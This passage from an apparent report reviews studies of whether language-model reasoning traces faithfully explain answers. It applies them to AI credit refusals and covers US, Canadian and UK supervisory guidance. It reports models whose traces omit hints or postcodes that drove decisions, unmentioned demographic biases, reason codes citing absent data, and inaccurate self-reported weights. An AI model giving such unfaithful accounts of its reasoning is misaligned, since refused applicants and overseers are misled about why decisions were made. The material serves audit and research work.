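Researchers usually use software to decide which of thousands of traces acknowledge the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, March 2026) showed how much the choice of software matters. Young gave 12 open models 498 exam questions with five types of hint. In about a third of the 29,880 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three automated methods were then used to assess the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested".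 The second ran the same search and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

| Judge | All 12 models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 74.4% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Text search and panel | 82.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

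The figures are the shares of traces that each judge rated as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models according to the search and panel, but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. A developer asking which of these two models is more faithful could therefore get opposite answers from two reasonable judges.

The judges disagreed most about hints that expressed someone's opinion. The search and panel rated 97.3% of those traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated only 53.9% as faithful. They differed on 885 traces, and Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter on 883 of them. Young attributes this to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A trace might note that a professor favours option B, work through the science, and arrive at B without giving the professor's view as a reason.

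The same ambiguity would arise with loans. If a model begins its trace by copying out the application, a text search will find the postcode in every trace. A judge that looks for reasons is closer to what a lender needs, but it still sees only the text, so it may be rating plausibility, or how convincingly the trace presents the hint as a reason. Young doesn't claim that any of the three judges is correct, and concludes that rates measured with different judges are not comparable. The 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in Anthropic's test and the 74.8% and 94.8% here may therefore reflect the methods more than the model.

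### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Researchers can test whether a trace affected the answer by changing its text and letting the model answer again. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes, or replaced the text with dots. If the answer stayed the same, they inferred that the model had not needed the trace, and saw no strong reason to think such reasoning faithful. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, models relied on their traces more as size increased to about 13 billion parameters, then less beyond that. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that this conclusion came from a single family of models.

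Lanham and colleagues suggested that the decline has a harmless cause, since larger models can answer more questions without a trace. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* takes this further with a thought experiment. A machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then starts a sentence about the most common language in Paris and releases you just before the end. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but the test would count you as unfaithful to your own reasoning.

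If altering the trace changes the answer, the model was using the altered text. An unchanged answer shows that the model could do without that text, but the original trace may still have been accurate. Suppose the lender edits the example trace to put the applicant's utilisation at 8%, and the model still refuses her because the application has the correct figure of 80%. The trace fails the test, although the lender would probably want the model to use the correct figure.

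Zaman and Srivastava applied two tests of this kind to traces that did not mention a hint. The first replaces the trace with three dots. With the professor's hint, this changed the answer for about 20% to 40% of these traces from Llama-3.2-3B, and generally for fewer than 20% from the other two models. The second test retrains the model to "unlearn" one step of the reasoning, then has it answer without a trace. A trace passes if unlearning at least one step changes the answer. With the professor's hint, between 65% and 94% of the eligible traces from Llama-3.2-3B passed, depending on the dataset, but only 0% to 34% of those from Gemma-3-4B. Because only one step has to matter, a trace that correctly cited utilisation but omitted the postcode could easily pass.

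### How the measurement changes the effect

Kang and colleagues at Brown University found a deeper problem with tests that corrupt traces. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and standardised traces for 256 additions of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, for example, the trace first reaches 511, then adds 30 to get 541. They changed the 511 to 611 in the second addition. A model that depended on the text would write 641.

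The output followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps in the trace. Even when the model only had to copy the final total, it gave the altered total about half the time and the original one otherwise. This suggests the model had often worked out the answer independently of the written steps.

A further experiment complicates that reading. The model's attention mechanism determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from additions with unaltered traces, then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed an altered trace. For the one step they tested, the output followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when attention could adjust freely. Imposing patterns from other altered traces gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention does not by itself explain the rise.

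The model therefore seems to rely on its written steps much more in normal use than when someone tampers with them, which makes it find another route to the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the model continue freely after an error and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the mistake in 73% of them and carried it through to a wrong total in 3%. In the remaining 23%, it reached the right answer by an odd detour or by ignoring its own steps.

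A trace that fails a corruption test may therefore have contributed to the answer before researchers corrupted it. Nobody knows how large this effect is for loan decisions. In an addition problem, the model can work out the one right answer from the question, but a borderline loan application may give it no such way to check an altered argument.

### Causal mediation

A factor such as a hint or a postcode can influence the answer directly, or by changing the trace. Causal mediation analysis separates these two effects by combining each version of the input with each version of the trace. Zaman and Srivastava define them as

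direct effect = average of [p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

where x is the original input, x_h is the input with the hint, c and c_h are the traces the model writes for each, and p is the probability of the hinted answer. For the postcode, the "hinted answer" is a refusal. Some invented figures show how the calculation works:

| Postcode in the application | Trace | Probability of refusal |
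|---|---|---|
| Other postcode | Written for the other postcode | 0.30 |
| Applicant's postcode | Written for the other postcode | 0.40 |
| Other postcode | Written for the applicant's postcode | 0.75 |
| Applicant's postcode | Written for the applicant's postcode | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.45. They add up to slightly more than the total effect of 0.50 because each is smaller when the other is present. Most of the postcode's influence therefore passes through the trace, although the trace never mentions the postcode. The postcode leads the model to write that three years of credit history is too short, and that sentence makes a refusal more likely.

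In traces that didn't mention the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three of their models and all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was in the metadata, where it plainly stated the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares.

An indirect effect proves that the trace influenced the answer, but the reasons in the trace may still not be the real ones. The model could have written a one-sided argument for the hinted answer and then followed it. If the effect is almost entirely direct, the factor bypassed the trace, and reading the trace more carefully would not reveal how the factor affected the answer. The method also pairs applications with traces that the model wrote for other applications, so the Brown results are a reason for caution here too.

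Other researchers intervene inside the model. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) recorded internal features when a prompt included worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then copied them into runs without worked solutions. This raised the probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. The features came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the result shows that worked examples change a model's internal state, but not that a written trace produced an answer.

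### Predicting other answers from the explanation

In the prediction test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an observer sees a case and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

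If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or one third.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. The data covered health, employment, moral dilemmas, census incomes and a bank's marketing campaign, but not lending. Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points, for scores of 11% to 37%. The main results use explanations written for the user, but the researchers drew the same conclusions from reasoning traces.

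They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes achieved roughly nine tenths of the original scores, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply without access to how the first one reached its answer.

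A good score shows that, on average, the explanations contain information about how the model treats similar cases. It doesn't show that the model used them to reach its answers, or that any single explanation is complete. A low score can mean that the explanations are misleading, that the observers were weak, or that the model's answers were erratic. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 36%, but even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored only 78%.

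This test can detect that an explanation omits the postcode without searching the text for it. An observer who reads that the applicant's credit history is too short will expect the model to refuse her at any address, and will be wrong about the other postcode. But the test has to include pairs that differ in postcode, and an average over thousands of other pairs could hide the failure. In the census data, changes to education or occupation were more likely than other changes to expose a highly misleading explanation, but changes to race, sex or age were not. The researchers conclude that the misleading explanations were mostly a result of the models' difficulty in describing how they used the most relevant facts, not an effect of hidden social bias.

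### Whether a trace is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation without further checks. They call a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it includes all the relevant causes. Besides planted hints, they cite traces in which the model makes an error and later corrects it without saying so. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have used a calculation that it didn't write down.

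"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" raises the concern that researchers already trust traces too much. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to make models interpretable. The paper still supports using traces for communication and for finding mistakes, and suggests checking them with experiments on the model.

In the published version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which adds reasoning models to the tests, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) reply that critics have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model combines many influences in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. They argue that the absence of the hint does not prove a trace unfaithful, but they don't claim that all traces are faithful. They also warn that developers who train models to pass the hint test may get traces that name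 hints more often without describing decisions any better.

To support this, they generated 128 traces per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k traces leading to the hinted answer would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and k = 16, this probability was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for both Llama models. With the other two hints, increasing k barely raised it. They conclude that many omissions result from too little room to write.

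The 90% figure is possible even if individual traces rarely mention the hint. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 traces would do so 89% of the time. A refused applicant gets a decision based on one trace, so it doesn't help her if the model would have mentioned her postcode in another.

The two sides mostly agree about the experiments and disagree about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues would call the trace in the postcode example unfaithful because of the omission, while Zaman and Srivastava might call it faithful but incomplete. The online essay sides with the defenders of traces and correctly points out that people also leave out many influences when they explain their decisions. This doesn't help a US lender, because an employee who omitted a principal reason from an adverse action notice would also be breaking the rules. Barez and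 colleagues' stricter standard is therefore appropriate for these notices.

### Tests on loan decisions

The results so far come from exam questions, arithmetic and general classification data, and a lender can only assume that they carry over. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of traces in lending. Seven models approved or rejected 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model read a few of the applications and proposed factors that might affect the decisions. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of every application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed it. Arcuschin and colleagues reported a factor as an "unverbalized bias" if it shifted approvals significantly and was cited in at most 30% of the traces for applications where the decision flipped between versions.

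Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by up to 6.0 points and religious minorities by 3.7. In one case, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed its decision. The finances were identical, but in one trace the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and in the other it decided that good credit outweighed the ratio. The postcode example follows the same pattern.

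These average effects are small, so most decisions didn't depend on the hidden factors. The researchers also tested their method by secretly instructing a model to be biased, and the method detected 85% of the planted biases. However, it counts a factor as mentioned even if the trace dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast's traces, for instance, often included applicants' demographics and described them as irrelevant to underwriting. If such a factor did change the decision, the trace was false, which is arguably worse than an omission, but the method wouldn't list the factor.

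*Hidden in the Reasons* comes closest to testing the effect of a postcode, although its four small models gave reason codes instead of traces. The researchers took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and paired each with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest gap, refusing 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the same applications when the paired neighbourhood was substituted. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share and left out credit scores, so the neighbourhood may have influenced decisions more than a postcode would in practice.

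The models had to write the decision on one line and the reasons on the next, so the reasons could not have influenced the decision. Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history in 52.6% of refusals for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of those for the matched White ones, though the prompt contained no credit history.

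Changing an input and finding no effect doesn't guarantee that the model ignores that input, either. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White Americans. The model treated both groups alike, but its internal activity differed between them. When the researchers amplified that difference at certain layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions of one kind. They amplified it by up to 40 times, so this doesn't show that names affect ordinary decisions, but it does suggest that equal treatment could be fragile. They also brought out bias with reworded prompts that didn't ask for it. The model answered with a single letter, so the experiment had no traces to examine.

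### Testing the postcode

The lender in the example has an advantage over most researchers because it already suspects the postcode. It could run the following tests. The results are invented to match the earlier mediation figures, and each count is out of 100 runs unless stated otherwise.

| Test | Result | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the postcode | 80 refusals with hers, 30 with the other | The postcode affects the decision |
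| Look for the postcode as a reason in all 200 traces | 6 traces give it | The traces are usually incomplete |
| Lower her utilisation to 30% and keep her postcode | 35 refusals instead of 80 | Utilisation also matters, so the trace was right to cite it |
| Replace her trace with dots | 55 refusals instead of 80 | The trace was not idle |
| Give the other application her trace | 75 refusals instead of 30 | Much of the postcode's effect passes through the text |
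| Ask an observer who has read her trace to predict the result for the other postcode | The observer usually predicts a refusal | The trace misleads readers about what would change the decision |

One run of each version would not be enough. With these rates, 56% of single pairs of runs would show a refusal for her postcode and an approval for the other. If the postcode had no effect and the model refused half of all such applications at random, 25% of pairs would show the same pattern.

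The first two tests are the most important for the notice because they show that the postcode made a large difference and that the traces rarely gave it as a reason. A notice based on her trace would therefore probably omit a principal reason. The results with dots and exchanged traces are more useful to engineers, who need to know whether changing the trace would change the decision. None of the tests would have helped a lender that had not thought of the postcode. Arcuschin and colleagues address this by having a language model propose the factors, but their method still misses any factor that model doesn't propose.

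Once the lender knows about the effect, it can remove the postcode from the application and then check whether other details, such as the name of a local employer, have the same influence. Telling the model to ignore the postcode is less dependable. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, an instruction to disregard the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.1 to 4.6. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B also began to cite credit history more often in its reasons for applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

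## Decision records and what financial supervisors ask of them

All the tests of the postcode involve running the application again. If the customer complains months later, or an examiner visits, the lender can rerun it only if it stored everything that went into the first run. For the example formula, that means the three inputs, the coefficients and the threshold. The record for a language model has to be much longer.

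| What to store | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the model received them | Card balances and credit files change every month |
| Model version | A retrained model may give another score, or the same score for other reasons |
| The full prompt, including the template | Wording and field order can change a language model's answer |
| Settings, such as temperature and random seed | They control how chance affects the answer |
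| Retrieved documents | Software may have added extracts from a lending policy that the lender has since rewritten |
| Score, threshold and complete output | Without them there is nothing to compare the rerun with |
| Human actions, with times | An employee may have corrected an input or overruled the model |

Suppose the lender keeps only the example applicant's account number and looks up her card utilisation when she complains. By then it has fallen from 80% to 60%, so the formula gives 0.33 instead of 0.475. The lender would still refuse her, but it can't tell whether the score changed because her utilisation fell, the model was updated or the original calculation was wrong.

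The temperature determines how strongly a language model favours its most likely next token. If, at a temperature of 1, "refuse" has a probability of 0.8 and "approve" has 0.2, the odds of refusal are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the model refuses 94% of the time. At zero it always refuses. A lender that did not record the temperature could therefore rerun the same prompt on the same model and still misjudge how close the decision was.

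### What a rerun shows

If the formula returns 0.475 again, the lender knows that the recorded inputs and version produce the recorded score. It can then change the inputs to find out which changes would have got the applicant approved, even if nobody calculated this at the time. The match doesn't show that her utilisation was 80%, or that the employee who handled her case followed the score.

A language model that samples its words may give different answers to the same prompt. This results from how the model chooses each token, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors worldwide. The paper cites a warning from the Swiss supervisor FINMA that nobody can critically assess results that cannot be understood, explained or reproduced.

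In the postcode example, the model refused the applicant in 80 of 100 runs. A single rerun would approve her about a fifth of the time, so an approval would not show that the record was wrong. A hundred reruns would estimate the refusal rate to within about eight percentage points. If all hundred approved her, the true refusal rate would probably be below 3%, so either the original refusal was a rare outcome or the record omits something that affected the decision.

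The reruns show how the model tends to treat her application, but not why the original draw went against her, because that was partly due to chance. Storing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, can make the draws repeatable if the provider allows it. Even then, tiny rounding differences between machines can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

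Many lenders use a language model that another company runs. When the provider retires that version, the lender still has the old prompts and answers but can no longer test the model that produced the answers. Changing the postcode in an old prompt and running it on the replacement model would show only whether the replacement is sensitive to postcodes. A lender that expects complaints therefore has to run its tests before the provider withdraws the model, or use a model whose weights it can keep.

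Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning trace. If the summary doesn't mention the postcode, the lender can't tell whether the postcode was missing from the trace or only from the summary. The lender also can't replace the trace with dots or swap it with another applicant's, because it never had the original text.

### Recorded reasons and actual causes

A lender can prove that it hasn't altered a stored text by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone changes a single character, and lodging it with an outside party on the day of the decision. If the lender later faces a complaint, it can't replace a weak reason with a better one undetected. But the hash doesn't show whether the text is accurate. A trace that attributes a refusal to the applicant's short credit history, and omits that her postcode also affected the decision, would have an equally valid hash.

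Timestamps in a record can sometimes rule out a cause. If the system refused an applicant at 10:02 and a language model wrote the rationale at 10:04, the rationale did not produce the refusal, though it might still describe the reasons correctly. A trace written before the answer could have influenced it, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

The reasons employees give call for the same caution. In FinRegLab's middle band, an employee reviews the application and might write "unstable employment" after refusing it. The note proves only that the employee gave this reason. If the screen had already shown the model's recommendation to refuse, the employee may have looked for a reason to agree. A lender can get better evidence by having employees record their own assessment before they see the score, and by storing both.

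A financial supervisor can't test an employee's decision by giving them the same case again, because they will remember it and probably defend their first decision, but it can look for patterns across many files. Suppose one reviewer refuses 60 of 100 applicants with gaps in their employment from one district and 30 of 100 from another, and cites the gaps every time. The gaps alone can't explain the difference. The applicants may differ in other ways, so the next step would be to give several reviewers matched files that differ only in the address.

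Records also help to test claims of human oversight. Supervisors distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone acts on it, and a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. If a log shows that an employee approved forty refusals in five minutes, it is good evidence that nobody read the files, even though the employee's name beside every refusal suggests a human in the loop.

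### What US supervisors ask

Bank supervision differs from consumer law in its focus on model risk, the possibility that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also replaces a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

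The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. Supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still applies, so a bank that sends false reasons to refused applicants faces the same legal risk as before.

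SR 26-2 describes three parts of validating a model. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, monitoring checks that the model keeps working, and a review of "conceptual soundness" examines its design and assumptions. SR 26-2 suggests that for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be a more practical way to assess soundness than evaluating the underlying theory.

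Interpretability is therefore one option among several, but benchmarking is a poor substitute for it if the bank has to give reasons. The two formulas discussed earlier, one with enquiries and one without, gave the example applicant the same probability. Benchmarking one against the other would have shown no difference for her, but the bank could truthfully cite her enquiries only if it had used the formula that included them.

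SR 26-2 has few recommendations about individual decisions. It recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models and adequate documentation. It links documentation to continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing models. A bank could follow these recommendations and still be unable to reconstruct why it refused a particular person. The agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code or data for models it buys from vendors, but still recommend that it understand the design and monitor the results.

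SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which takes actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves the choice of controls for them to each bank's own risk management. If a lender scores applicants with boosted trees and uses a language model to turn the SHAP values into a letter, the guidance covers the trees but not the language model, even though the language model can introduce a false reason that neither the trees nor SHAP produced. The guidance also excludes a fixed rule against recent bankruptcies, because the agencies don't count deterministic rules without a statistical basis as models.

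American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, criticizes the guidance for leaving banks to work out many questions about AI themselves. The agencies had announced plans to request information on how model risk management should apply to AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC report that Goodwin discusses lists lack of explainability among the challenges of more advanced AI.

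### The "super intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC takes the term from a recent executive order and uses it for everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies. The term does not mean that a system outperforms humans. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, but it is mainly relevant to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

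None of the framework's sixteen components, which include model risk, compliance, testing, and documentation and auditability, is devoted to explainability. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework lists explainability as one of several factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of a use, along with factors such as the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The framework also acknowledges, in its compliance component, that a system's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law.

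The OCC wants a system's risk rating to depend more on what the system could do than on how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, and it should place credit refusals among the highest risks. But the OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks, which don't have to use it to assess themselves. Examiners learn from it that opacity can be a problem, but it gives them no test of whether a bank's stated reasons are accurate.

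The campaign group Better Markets, which wants stricter financial regulation, considers the OCC's AI framework inadequate. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who leads the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal could call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil said the framework neglects the responsibility of boards and senior managers and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

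In an August submission, Better Markets (2026) had already called for the reversal of SR 26-2's exclusion, arguing that it leaves banks to govern the riskiest and least understood systems themselves.

The OCC argues that existing rules already apply to AI. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency takes a technology-neutral approach and expects banks to operate safely and lawfully whatever tools they use. Examiners should tailor their work to the importance of each use and the size of the bank. A separate rulebook for AI might also become outdated quickly. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly.

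Some of the criticism goes too far, since the framework acknowledges that outcomes may be hard to explain and, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, its governance component allows boards to assign responsibility for AI. Basil's criticism about consistency is stronger. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet the governance component suggests that boards may establish one. The two statements are compatible, but a bank could reasonably wonder which approach the examiner prefers.

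The OCC is right that a lender's legal duty to explain its decisions doesn't depend on this framework. But compliance is hard to check, because an examiner can't tell from a well-written notice whether the reasons are the ones the model used. Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, which would largely repeat existing law. Its proposal for independent audits of lending models would add more, since an auditor with the model and the records could change the inputs to test the stated reasons.

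### Canada, the United Kingdom and insurance

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has taken a broader approach. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and all their models, including those from outside suppliers, according to the law firm Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). Firms asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and OSFI added it throughout the model's life cycle. The demands vary with the firm's size and risk. In July 2026, Friesen (2026) noted in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that firms had less than a year left to prepare.

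| Text | Date | Applies to | Treatment of explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets; excludes generative and agentic AI | Interpretability measures are one way to assess soundness |
| OCC framework (US) | November 2026 | Examiners of national banks | One possible factor in rating risk |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Published September 2025, effective May 2027 | All federally regulated institutions and all models | Guidance for each stage of a model's life |
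| Model risk management principles (UK) | Published May 2023, effective May 2024 | Banks | Low explainability makes a model count as more complex |
| Insurance supervisors' application paper | July 2025 | Supervisors of insurers worldwide | Insurers should explain outcomes meaningfully |

The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, issued the UK principles. It defines explainability as how far people can understand in non-technical terms how a model works. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe them, the principles expect banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate these to its users. This expectation mostly concerns people inside the bank, so a refused borrower might get a bad account of the model even if a risk manager gets a good one.

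The paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors goes further on outcomes. It explains how the association's existing principles apply to AI, and advises supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where a system materially affects customers or an insurer's solvency. Insurers could use SHAP or LIME if they recognise their limits. If the risks are high or the tools inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. For highly complex systems that they can't explain well enough, they should consider guardrails and human oversight, and document them. The paper also notes that an auditor needs more technical detail than a policyholder.

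Supervisors also differ on third-party models that a firm doesn't fully understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such models unfit for purpose. Japan's supervisor accepts that firms may have to validate them with the best information available. The stricter rule would affect many firms. In a 2024 UK survey, half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because of third-party models.

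### Accepting limited explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that many of these guidelines require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. A model that is hard to explain and has an important use gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements. Enforcing these requirements strictly could keep banks from using models that predict losses better.

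They propose allowing some exceptions. A firm would first have to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly" better, the supervisor could accept it even though it didn't fully meet the standard for explainability. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was.

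The firm would also need safeguards, which could include monitoring, stricter data governance, human oversight and frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them run by outsiders. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. Where a model could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it quickly if it found a flaw. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain types of exposure or set a minimum for the calculated amount.

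This trade-off is reasonable when the main danger is that the bank misjudges its losses. A wrong forecast eventually shows up in the accounts, and a capital floor limits the damage in the meantime. These safeguards are weaker for a refused applicant. If her postcode makes a refusal much more likely, that effect could be stable and pass repeatability tests for years. Performance figures also depend on the loans the bank made. If it wrongly refuses someone, it never sees her repay, so its records contain no error to investigate.

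A human reviewer could catch such cases but needs to know what to look for, because a high score and a persuasive list of reasons give little cause to object.

### Hsu's case for actionability

Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC as acting comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, thinks regulators are wrong to ask for interpretability rather than actionability. He argues this in the working paper *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025) and in a shorter article, *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*. He wrote both before SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7.

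According to Hsu, banks valued interpretability because it helped them find and fix faults. Risk managers trust a conventional model because, when it fails, they can take it apart, find a wrong trading position or a badly set parameter, and correct it. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of parameters in a language model. Hsu argues that a bank can still pursue that goal by making enough of the process visible to act when something goes wrong. Many of the faults may lie outside the language model, in the search tools, filters and other software that make up the rest of the system.

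Hsu's main example is a money-laundering alert. He divides the investigation into ten fixed prompts that the compliance team writes in advance. The simplest approach would be to give a language model the transaction and ask whether it is suspicious, but if it wrongly answered no, the bank would have no individual step to correct. In the US, the process can end with the bank filing a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The last column adds what a bank could use to check each output.

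| Prompt | What the model has to do | What the bank can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt the role of investigator and cite the rules it applies | The text of the rules |
| 2 | Summarise the transaction | The payment record |
| 3 | Mark each warning sign true or false, and check sanctions and news | The bank's definitions and the sanctions list |
| 4 | Give a risk score from 0 to 100 and the top five drivers with percentage weights | Later outcomes for the score, if known; no record for the weights |
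| 5 | Find linked customers and devices and describe unusual patterns | The bank's databases |
| 6 | Rank possible explanations, innocent or criminal | Further investigation |
| 7 | List missing customer information that matters | The customer's file |
| 8 | Write a narrative of who did what, when and why | The payment record and earlier outputs |
| 9 | Check that the narrative has everything a report needs | The official requirements |
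| 10 | Recommend filing, not filing or escalating, with reasons | The bank's policy thresholds |

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on three consecutive days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer who stays just below that amount may be trying to avoid a report. The workflow clears the customer, but an analyst disagrees. According to the log, prompt 3 marked "repeated deposits just under the limit" as false because the bank's definition required more than three deposits. The compliance team changes the definition and reruns its stored alerts to see which other results change. It can find and fix this serious fault without knowing how the model works internally.

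The method has another advantage over reading a reasoning trace, which Hsu could emphasize more. A model can reach its answer without relying on its trace, but separate prompts let the bank control what each step receives. If the final prompt contains only the flags, the score and the policy, the customer's name can't influence that step directly. The name could still affect the score in prompt 4, unless the bank removes it there too. This protection is lost if all ten prompts share one conversation.

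Writing the steps down also exposes design mistakes. In Hsu's sequence, the model gives its risk score in prompt 4 and finds linked customers in prompt 5. The score therefore can't reflect those links, such as a connection to a known fraudster, yet the recommendation in prompt 10 relies on it. A reviewer reading the sequence can see this and move the score to a later step.

### Errors the log does not reveal

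Prompt 4 is also the weakest part of the approach, because it has the model list the factors behind its own output, with percentage weights. In tests by AlMarri and colleagues, four small language models often got even the direction of an input's effect wrong. Newer models may do better, but a bank has no record to check the percentages against.

Two hypothetical customers have identical transactions, but one has a common local surname and the other a foreign one. The model scores the first 62 and the second 74, and the bank escalates at 70. Both logs list cash deposits as the main driver, with a weight of 40%, and each looks fine by itself. An analyst who decides that the second score is too high and relies on the log will look at how the model treats cash deposits. Changing that might bring this customer below 70, but it would also lower the scores of people who deserve scrutiny and leave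 the effect of the surname in place.

The bank could find the cause by swapping the surnames and rerunning prompt 4 many times. This partly supports Hsu, since nobody has to look inside the model. But the experiment also gives the bank a faithful account of the score, which the model's own list of drivers did not. The bank needs such an account to choose the right repair for this kind of error, but it has to suspect the surname before it can run the test.

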